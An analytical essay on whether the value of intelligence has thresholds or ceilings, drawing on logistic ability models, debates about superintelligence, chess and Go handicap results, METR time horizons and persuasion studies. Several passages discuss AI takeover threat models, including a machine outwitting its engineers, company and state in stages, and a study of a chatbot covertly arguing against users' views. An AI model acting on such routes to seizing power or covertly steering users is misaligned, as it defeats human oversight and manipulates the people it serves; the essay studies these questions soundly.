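A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, about 2.718. Test designers call this the Rasch model. It is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent, and one unit equals about 174 rating points.

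Suppose people's abilities run from −2 to 2, and a machine has an ability of 10.

| Difficulty of the task | Least able person (−2) | Average person (0) | Ablest person (2) | Machine (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.995% |
| 8 | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 88% |
| 16 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.25% |

On the task at 0, the most able person's chance of success is 76 percentage points higher than the least able person's. On the tasks at −8 and 8, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone with data only on people would conclude that ability is nearly useless for both. That would be right about the easy task at −8, where nobody has room to improve, but wrong about the task at 8, which the machine usually solves.

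A small difference in percentage points can also be a large ratio. On the task at 8, the most able person succeeds about once in 400 attempts and the least able about once in 22,000, so the most able is about 54 times as likely to succeed. On the task at −8, the least able person is about 54 times as likely to fail, which would matter a great deal in a task such as landing an aeroplane.

### Hanania's narrow band

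Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Understanding that 5 × 5 = 25 might take an IQ of 95, and a higher IQ adds nothing. He expects someone with an IQ of 120 to talk more sense than someone with an IQ of 80 about how America could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better still. He says no amount of intelligence, "at least on the scales we're used to", would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play for the Kansas City Chiefs. Hanania thinks people overrate intelligence because they focus on a narrow band of tasks, such as graduating from college, at which some people succeed and others fail. He also says his confidence in the essay is pretty low.

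The logistic model supports his claim about the band. If task difficulties were spread evenly from −50 to 50, only about 8 percent of tasks would separate the ablest person from the least able by more than 10 percentage points. But returns would not diminish, because each extra unit of ability would bring another 1 percent of all tasks within reach. The band is narrow at every level of ability, and it moves up as ability rises.

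Uneven difficulties produce other shapes. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks have a difficulty of −8, ten have a difficulty of 0, and the remaining 40 are either all at 8 or all at 30. The table shows how many tasks someone could expect to solve.

| Ability | Hard tasks at 8 | Hard tasks at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 51 | 51 |
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 95 | 60 |

The human rows are identical in both worlds. In one, the machine solves nearly everything, and in the other it solves one more task than the best human. Hanania's observation that people of all abilities fail at many problems is therefore consistent with either a plateau or a later jump. Which one occurs depends on how hard the unsolved problems are.

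Some of them are surely near 30. One of his examples is forecasting world GDP in 2250, where much of the error is probably irreducible. Others looked hopeless but turned out not to be. Mathematicians tried and failed for 87 years to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, before an AI model disproved it in 2026, as the economist Noah Smith relates in his newsletter Noahpinion.

Hanania also considers a machine that gains power in stages, by outwitting its engineers, then its company, then a state. He expects each stage to be harder than the last because complexity grows faster than the number of people involved (three people form three pairs, while six form 15). The time this takes would also allow people and rival AIs to respond.

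In the logistic model, a plan with many stages has a sharper threshold than any one stage. Suppose a plan has ten equally difficult stages and all of them must succeed. A machine that succeeds at each stage half the time completes the plan 0.1 percent of the time. Two more units of ability raise its chance at each stage to 88 percent and its chance of completing the plan to 28 percent, and another two raise them to 98 and 83 percent. If Hanania is right that the later stages are much harder, one of them could still block the plan even if the rest became easy. One of his readers answers that a superintelligence need not go through politics, a route Hanania considers nearly impossible, because scientific discoveries might let it take control by force, though nobody knows how difficult that would be.

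### From chimpanzees to humans

The best evidence for thresholds is that humans seem to have crossed one. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees', yet humans decide whether chimpanzees survive. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He attributes most of the difference to better mental algorithms, because if a larger brain were enough, our small-brained ancestors would have evolved into us much faster. He also sees no sign that successive improvements took longer and longer to evolve, as they might have if returns had been diminishing.

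He expected AI to reach a further threshold when it could predict protein structures and use proteins to build nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and biologists found it very useful, but nobody gained sudden power from it. This doesn't refute him, since he meant a system that could also do the building, but it does show that solving one step of a plan with several may be worth little on its own.

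Chimpanzees and humans are also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, looks for other cases and finds none. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards quite often kill them, and the cleverest animal in a region doesn't usually control it. The writer concludes that humans differ in kind from other animals, and that it's an open question whether future AI will differ in kind from us.

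### Davis's elephant

Ernest Davis makes the same point in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom argued that a relatively small increase in brain size gave humans their spectacular power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A chimpanzee's brain is roughly a thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, but chimpanzees have little more control over the planet than mice do. Bostrom expects AI to compare to us as we compare to mice, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain is about 10,000 times as heavy as a mouse's.

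Davis's example is a strong objection to the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionally more power. It is a weaker objection to the view that power jumps at certain thresholds. If a thousandfold increase did very little and a further three- or fourfold increase did an enormous amount, that is the pattern thresholds would produce. But the example also suggests that thresholds can be very far apart, so the next one could be far above the level of the first superhuman machines.

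The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that the gap between elephants and mice is a poor guide because AI could have advantages that no mammal has over another. Software can copy itself, share memories and edit its own code. Transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire. Evolution would have had great difficulty producing any of these advantages, so their absence from nature is weak evidence that engineers can't produce them.

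Davis had anticipated the point about speed. He writes that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do everything the faster one can if you wait ten times as long. MIRI replies that saving time is the danger. At a million times human speed, a community of AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 in a day.

In the logistic model, speed can substitute for ability by allowing more attempts. The most able person has slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving the task at 16, and a million independent attempts would raise that chance to 56 percent. But a mind that fails once often fails again for the same reason. If Yudkowsky is right that no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work, extra attempts sometimes add nothing.

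Faster thinking also shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If a project needs nine years of thought and one year of experiments, a millionfold speed-up cuts it from ten years to just over one. MIRI concedes that a breakthrough might require people to build a particle accelerator first. Davis is therefore wrong to dismiss speed, but MIRI's figures are an upper limit that only a project consisting entirely of thought could reach.

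MIRI also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and suggests that they could become dominant. This person would be no cleverer than the people they met, but would have the advantage of a thousand years of other people's discoveries.

### Whether culture was the threshold

In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) argues that such inherited knowledge, rather than individual intelligence, explains humans' success. Burke and Wills, who led an expedition across Australia in 1860, became stranded at a creek where local people lived comfortably. The explorers lacked skills that any local adolescent had. They couldn't fish or hunt effectively, and although they had seen the locals make bread from a fern called nardoo, they didn't know how to prepare it so that it wasn't toxic.

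Henrich's other main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland. Over the next 10,000 years its few thousand people lost, or never developed, fishing, bone tools, boomerangs and warm clothing, and ended up with only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland kept nearly all of these tools and had hundreds more. Henrich argues that a small group loses skills more easily because it has fewer experts to learn from. He thinks innate differences are unlikely to explain Tasmania's losses.

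He and Michael Muthukrishna tested this on 100 people in a laboratory. Each participant tried to reproduce a picture with complicated editing software and then wrote instructions for the next generation. Some had one teacher from the previous generation and others had five. By the tenth generation, everyone with five teachers was more skilful than everyone with one.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans to see what abilities humans have before culture shapes them. The tests included physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and social ones, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

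| Share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other. They also suggest that the distinctively human skill may instead be understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on some physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause.

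The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the experiment compared nearly grown apes with toddlers. Henrich points out that humans get much smarter between the ages of 2.5 and 25 and that apes don't. He credits culture, but the brain also matures in those years, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The physical tasks also may not be very good at detecting general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that baboons and macaques got results largely comparable to those of apes.

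Culture doesn't remove the threshold, because a small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much people know. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the stock of techniques levels off at 20. At 90 percent it levels off at 100, and at 99 percent it reaches 1,000. Now suppose people also use old techniques to invent new ones, adding one per generation for every 20 they know. The stock still levels off if copying loses more than 5 percent per generation, but it grows without limit if copying loses less.

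*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes a much more detailed simulation, in which bigger brains store more knowledge, which in turn supports bigger brains. Brain size and knowledge drove each other up in a human-like take-off, but only under narrow conditions. This is consistent with a threshold that most species never cross.

Individual intelligence still matters in such a process, because somebody has to invent the techniques. In a computer experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people's reasoning was important for producing innovations, yet groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Henrich's slogan "It's not our intelligence" therefore goes too far. The forum essay *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also argues that a trait that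 sets modern humans apart need not have caused their rise. Chihuahuas, for example, are gentler than wolves, but nobody thinks their ancestors took over a niche by being gentle.

If culture was the threshold, the human case is a less direct precedent for AI. An AI that has read most of what people have written starts with the culture that took humans thousands of generations to accumulate, but people have that culture too. A commenter on the chimpanzee post argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could accumulate knowledge faster than humans but could not repeat the leap humans made.

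*Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes another reason the researcher Paul Christiano expects AI's progress to be smoother than evolution's. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a culture, so that ability could improve abruptly once it became useful. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should pick up the gains gradually. This is a reason to expect gradual progress, but it doesn't imply a low ceiling.

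### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, believes that humans have already crossed the last threshold. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Technology could give people more of both, so he thinks they could have any kind of thought that an AI could.

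The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees's view amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

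Patel asked Deutsch whether the fifth or more of American adults who score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and can't total a bank deposit slip, could invent a quantum algorithm. Deutsch said nothing in their hardware prevents it, except in cases of brain damage, which can't account for so many people. In his view, they lack the knowledge and the culture, much as an English speaker with no reason to learn Mandarin will never speak it.

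morningstar-daemon (2025), in *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, objects that this confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. The same is true of computers, which can all run the same programs given unlimited time and memory but are not equally capable. Alexander's calculator made of Minecraft blocks shows how large the difference can be. It could be extended to compute anything a supercomputer can, at a couple of sums a second.

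A person may also be able to follow the steps without understanding them. A commenter in the online discussion writes that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, but would have had no idea why he was doing it. He accepts that a future version of himself with a better brain might understand anything, but that person would no longer be in the human range, so the example offers little comfort to ordinary humans dealing with a superintelligence.

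An AI found the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, and Terence Tao, one of the world's best mathematicians, used AI to help him understand it. The result was therefore within human reach once it had been found, which supports Deutsch's view. But his view leaves out the advantage of finding a result first. In a contest for power, one side can lose to a move that it could eventually have understood.

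### A ball that is already round

François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, proposed a ceiling of a different kind in March 2026. According to natgurlain's *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter*, he had long defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He says improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller, and at some point the ball is nearly spherical.

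A guessing game has a bound of this kind. If one player thinks of one of a million objects and the other asks yes-or-no questions, each answer can at best halve the possibilities, so even a perfect questioner needs about 20 questions. Someone who names objects one by one needs around 500,000 on average. A sensible player might need 25, and a superintelligence could improve on that by only about five.

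Chollet thinks clever people are close to the bound, but not quite at it. He grants that machines will also have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. This may be because there is little more to know about choosing a place for lunch.

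Anyone can calculate the bound for the guessing game, but nobody has calculated it for physics or for running a company. Tao is evidence that most people are far from it in mathematics. A limit on how much a mind can learn from each piece of experience is also not a limit on what it can achieve, because a machine no better than a person at learning from an example could still study ten thousand times as many examples.

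Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual minds but gives reasons to expect large gains anyway. More data centres can run more copies of an AI, whereas a country can't manufacture more scientists. AI could also collect know-how that no individual possesses. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says that even Zeiss's staff can't fully explain how, because each knows only a few of the many tricks involved. Sensors throughout a factory might let an AI learn them all.

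His last reason is the most relevant to thresholds. For decades, linguists and programmers looked for simple laws of language and mostly failed. AI systems then learned to use language without such laws. Smith thinks other parts of nature and society may follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. If so, a group of people with good tools couldn't replace an AI system, because each person would have to understand a piece and pass it on. Language is only one example, and human brains had already mastered it, so it's weak evidence that such laws are common.

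*Limits to Learning*, another forum essay, argues that the available data puts a ceiling on the value of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days because it could generate as many practice games as it needed. A machine cannot practise taking over the world in that way, and one that tried would fail conspicuously before it succeeded. The essay asks whether you would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably choose the papers, but someone has to write them, and a machine that could do so in five years would have both the intelligence and the papers.

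### Telling a threshold from a ceiling

Failure at a task is poor evidence by itself that the task is impossible, because a machine just below a threshold also fails. Scores on the separate stages are more informative. In the ten-stage plan, one extra unit of ability raises the chance of success at each stage from 50 to 73 percent, while the chance of completing the whole plan rises only from 0.1 to 4 percent. Steady progress on every stage would suggest that a jump in the completion rate is coming. If one stage doesn't improve however able the systems become, it may be the ceiling.

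When AI matches the best humans at a task, researchers can check whether further gains in general ability still help. If several systems that differ greatly in other respects all got stuck at the same score, failed on the same questions, and didn't improve with more data or computing power, that would be good evidence of a ceiling, although a shared flaw in their training could produce the same results. A mathematical bound, such as the 20 questions in the guessing game, is better evidence where one exists.

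Human records can also help distinguish very hard tasks from impossible ones, if researchers compare the success rates of the most able people and average people. The most able should succeed many times as often on a very hard but solvable task, even if both groups nearly always fail, but no more often on an impossible one. This comparison requires a great many attempts, which exist for mathematical problems but not for seizing power.

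Researchers could test Chollet's claim about tools by giving teams of experts computers, plenty of time and the same data as an AI, and seeing whether they match its performance. If they do, the AI's lead comes from speed and memory. If they still can't after years of trying, humans probably haven't crossed the last threshold.

The state of the economy is a less useful guide. Smith observes that life has changed little even though he thinks machines are now cleverer than people. Some writers take this as a sign of diminishing returns to intelligence, but Smith also quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions. Either cause would produce slow growth, so we can't infer from slow growth how much a more able machine could do without those frictions.

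## Measuring the gap between the best humans and AI

Premise 5 of the reply is that AI could be far above the human range. Whether it would then reach the next threshold depends on the capability gap, the distance between the best humans and an AI system on a stated scale.

A useful scale has to meet four conditions. People and machines must do the same tasks. The scale must leave room above the best human, because a test on which the best person gets 98 percent can't show a lead of more than two points. A lead of 200 points must represent twice as much of something real as a lead of 100. And the scores must be linked to outcomes people care about, since a huge lead at something useless brings no power. Chess meets the first three conditions better than almost any other task but fails the fourth.

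### Chess without a rook

Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish 17.1 led with 3792 points in May on the fast-game list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another. By the Elo formula, a lead of 988 points means an expected score of 99.7 percent.

But we can't measure the gap by subtracting a human's Elo rating from an engine's, because Elo ratings predict results only among players who have played each other or are linked through common opponents, and CCRL's engines play only engines. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave the list's predictions unchanged. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in one variant with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another, but that doesn't mean it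 is 264 points better at the first.

Even games between people and engines wouldn't help much in measuring the gap. A human would score about 3 points in 1,000 games against an engine rated 1,000 Elo points higher, and about 1 point in 100,000 games against one rated 2,000 higher. Nobody will play enough games to tell these two gaps apart.

Handicap matches avoid the problem by starting the engine without one of its pieces, so the human has a chance. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs handicap versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero on his home computers. The results below come from Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, his replies to M ANSARI in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

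| Engine starts without | Time for each player | Human side | Result for the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 to 5 minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | No losses in about 180 games, about 15% drawn |
| Knight | 1 hour | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses (an older version) |
| Rook | 3 minutes | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
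| Rook | 90 minutes (the engine moved much faster) | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen | About a minute | Hikaru Nakamura | Match drawn |

Nakamura, who shares second place in the world, lost a fast match 14 to 2 to the engine, which played without a knight. He expected a missing rook to make much more difference, but he also lost the match in which the engine played without a rook, 9.5 to 4.5.

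In another contest, the engine gave up its queen for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded. He won 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

The engine manages this by keeping the board complicated until the human makes a mistake. It avoids even trades, because being behind 8 pieces to 9 is better than being behind 4 to 5. In Jerusalem, no player won with less than 97 percent accuracy on an automatic measure of move quality, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. One serious error by the human made the game close, and the engine usually went on to win.

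### What a handicap measures

A handicap match shows how much of some other resource an advantage in skill can replace, whereas a rating predicts who wins from an equal start. Kaufman values the missing knight at about three pawns, the rook at four and the queen at eight. Handicap matches are closer to what people want to know about AI and power, because a contest for power wouldn't start from equal positions. Governments have armies, money and legal authority. A machine might begin with none of these, so it matters how large a deficit its skill could make up.

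Thinking time is a resource too. Kaufman estimates that humans play rook-odds games about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. In slow chess, he thinks, a fair opponent for the engine without a rook would be rated about 2400, and without a knight about 2600. If so, Carlsen should score about 76 percent in slow games against an engine without a knight, and about 91 percent against one without a rook. The best human could therefore hold on to a lead of a single knight if he had time to think. (The engine in Jerusalem ran on home hardware and moved at blitz speed, so a more serious effort might do better.)

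These estimates also go out of date. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* used chess as an example of a modest gap, on the grounds that a computer playing without its queen could not beat the human champion. This still looks right for slow chess, but Nakamura only managed a draw in one-minute games with the same handicap.

General strength wasn't enough to produce these results. M ANSARI reports that an ordinary Stockfish without its queen is quite easy to beat. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the Leela volunteers trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger than the ordinary engine with adjusted settings. A player who analysed many public games in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* thinks the statistics are biased in Leela's favour. The Jerusalem event was a stricter test because it had prize money and supervised players.

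In Go, the weaker player can take a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game starts. In 1997 a program needed 11 stones to beat a child. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won. DeepMind had estimated in 2017 that a later AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, but that estimate, like engine ratings, came from games between programs and didn't necessarily apply to people.

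None of this evidence shows how far a lead in chess carries over to other activities. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts and finds that practice improves performance most in predictable activities. Chess masters and weather forecasters develop real skill because the rules stay the same and they soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't develop it. War, like poker, is a mixed case, since good moves reliably raise the chance of success but the result remains uncertain. The handicap engines had also played over a million games by December 2025, far more practice than politics or war allows.

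### Scales built from questions

The logistic model, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, can place people and machines on one scale. Researchers can estimate each question's difficulty from who gets it right, and each participant's ability from which questions they solve. Participants don't all have to answer every question, as long as their sets of questions overlap.

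The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI). A new model may never have been tested on an old benchmark, but the index can still compare it with older models because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch fixed them by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A model that scored 170 would therefore be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index only compares models with each other, so it can't show where the best human would be.

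*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates questions by what they demand rather than by how many test-takers fail them. A language model used written descriptions of each level to rate about 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each system a profile of 18 numbers, and a person who answered the same questions could have one too.

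Both methods work less well on questions that no human answers correctly. Suppose 1,000 people of average ability try a question and all fail. If average ability is 0 on the logistic model's scale, the question's difficulty is probably above 6, but it could equally be 8 or 30. ADeLe's written levels don't solve this, because nobody can describe in advance what separates two problems that no one has solved.

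Researchers can use machines' results to rank such questions by difficulty. But the measured distance from the best human then depends on a chain of comparisons, from people to weak models, from weak models to stronger ones, and so on. If each link has an independent error of 0.5, a chain of nine links has an error of about 1.5. Researchers must also assume that what is hard for machines is hard for people, and if that is wrong, the error could affect every link.

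### Time and cost

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours. It then gave AI systems the same tasks and fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. A system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. The system itself may take only a few minutes on a task of that length.

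Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon for 80 percent success was about five times shorter. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks left that the model failed. Companies have since released stronger models, which makes that shortage worse.

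This scale is more closely linked to outcomes than chess is, because everybody understands hours and long software tasks are worth money. But it doesn't work for the hardest tasks, because a task has a length only if somebody can finish it. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, so we know it takes longer than that but not how much longer, and we couldn't place a system that proved it on the scale. A horizon of a month would show that a system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a month, not that it is better than people.

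Cost gives a more direct comparison. If an expert charges $2,000 for a job and a machine does it equally well for $20, the machine is 100 times cheaper, however we define intelligence. A real example is Alexander's $8 forecast, which would have taken a human team weeks. But a ratio of costs is also undefined when people can't do the job at any price. Time and cost therefore work best for jobs that people can also do, where the gap matters least for premise 5.

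### Multiples of the human range

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines a superintelligence as a system that, in virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the typical professional.

If a typical chess professional is rated 2500, the rating a grandmaster needs, Carlsen is 304 points higher. A superintelligent player would be twice that gap, or 608 points, above Carlsen, at 3412, and would score about 97 percent against him. Engines are probably past this level in fast games. Even when it started without a knight, the engine Leela scored about 92 percent against grandmasters in the top 50, and it would presumably do far better with all its pieces.

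Other tasks don't have an agreed scale, so the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose a typical scientist writes two good papers a year and the best writes 20. By subtraction, the gap is 18 papers, and a superintelligence would have to beat the best scientist by twice that, writing 20 + 36 = 56 papers a year. By ratios, the gap is a factor of ten, and a superintelligence would have to write 10 × 10 = 100 times as many papers as the best scientist, or 2,000 a year, which is about 36 times the first target.

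Some tasks have no room for such a lead. Ordinary people score 62.8 on the forecasting scale ForecastBench uses, and typical superforecasters score 68.9. If those are the two reference points, a superintelligence would need to score 81.1, which irreducible error may make impossible. A strict reading of "virtually all" tasks could therefore rule out superintelligence even if a machine were far ahead at science and strategy.

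The definition is also hard to reconcile with premise 3. If the human range is narrow, twice the distance from a typical professional to the best human is also short. A system that only just met the definition would be close to people on the larger scale, and human data would be a fairly good guide to it. Defenders of the reply can't combine the narrow range from one argument with the word "superintelligence" from the other without checking that the distances are consistent.

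### The logarithm of computing power

Some people argue that an enormous gap between the best humans and AI is impossible because intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computing power. On this view, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of ability, so it is silly to talk about a machine with an IQ of 3000.

On a typical IQ question, the chance of a right answer rises from 10 to 90 percent over roughly 50 IQ points. On a typical AI benchmark, scores rise from 10 to 90 percent when effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) increases roughly tenfold. If both rises reflect the same gain in ability, a tenfold increase in effective computing power corresponds to about 50 IQ points. This estimate is rough, and anything from 25 to 100 points is plausible.

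At 50 points per tenfold increase, going from 100 to 3,000 would take 58 tenfold increases. Ordinary computer chips could provide perhaps five of these before reaching a physical limit on heat. Better algorithms might provide another five, though that number is a guess, and building far more data centres might provide two. Those 12 increases would add 600 points, or only 1,200 even at 100 points per increase.

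Chess provides some independent evidence that performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. Engines gained 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of computing power, or about 100 to 200 for each tenfold increase, and the gains continued after engines passed the best humans.

The conversion to IQ is much less reliable. IQ scores are ranks, and nobody ranks 193 SDs above the mean, so the calculation uses the logistic model's ability scale instead and still calls the result IQ. It also assumes that equal score gains on two different kinds of test represent equal gains in ability. Models' scores on unpublished IQ-style questions from Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, scores rose about 15 points per tenfold increase, not 50. Uneven abilities could explain the slower rise, since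 a model may be able to answer some questions on a test long before others.

"Effective" computing power is the other weak point. It includes gains from better algorithms, so physical limits on hardware don't cap it, and nobody knows how much algorithms could improve. In mathematics, for example, better methods made the 2021 forecast of 10³⁵ parameters obsolete within a few years.

Even if the argument is right, it leaves an IQ of 300 well within reach. It does rule out an IQ of 3000, but hardly anyone needs that for premise 5. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 81. If 50 IQ points do that, the 140 points between a person at 160 and a machine at 300 multiply the odds by about 220,000. If the person would solve a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the machine would solve it about two times in three. So even if ability grows slowly as computing power increases,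 the gap between what the person and the machine can do could be enormous.

### Persuading people

Patel thinks power comes mostly from getting people to work with you, so persuasion is a more relevant test than chess. Persuasion tests also measure the outcome directly, so there is no need to work out how scores relate to outcomes.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations have meaningful units and no obvious ceiling near the human level, so the comparison meets all four conditions for that one task. The study also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but does not refute it, because they meant persuading people to act against their own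 interests, and donors may be glad they gave.

A factor of three is a substantial lead, but it is smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. The canvassers were professionals, but the best fundraiser alive might do far better than them. We would need to know how much better before saying whether the system was superintelligent at fundraising by the AI Futures Project's definition.

The way an AI uses its skill may matter more than how skilled it is. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

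The two figures differ by a factor of 21, much more than the factor of three between AI and canvassers. Perhaps the topic rarely came up, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue, or perhaps people need to attend to an argument before it moves them. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that a persuasive machine could covertly steer a whole population through everyday chats, at least on a policy about which people already have views. It isn't evidence against open persuasion, which worked very well, though a donation or a change of opinion is a much smaller request than an army.

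### When there is no single gap

So far the gap has depended on the task. Machines lead people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers, by a rook's handicap in fast chess, and by a factor of three at raising donations. They have no measurable lead at forecasting.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that no average would be meaningful. It defines intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Nobody has a complete list of goals and environments, or a principled way to weight them, so for any formula that gives a system an overall score, an equally sensible formula would give a very different score. The paper calls AI a "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people, sometimes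 within one subject.

Suppose the best human scores 100 at both research and running a factory, and a machine scores 300 at research and 40 at running a factory. With equal weights, the machine averages 170, far above the best human. If running a factory gets 90 percent of the weight, the machine averages 66, well below the best human. The result depends on how the two tasks are weighted, which no measurement can settle.

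Even within one game, a single scale of skill can fail to rank players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo beats the champions, the champions would beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can put the three in order. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, later learned the attacker's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

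Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against reading too much into such failures. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. This is a fair point about intelligence, but it is less reassuring when a machine has opponents, who can look for the weaknesses that cause such failures.

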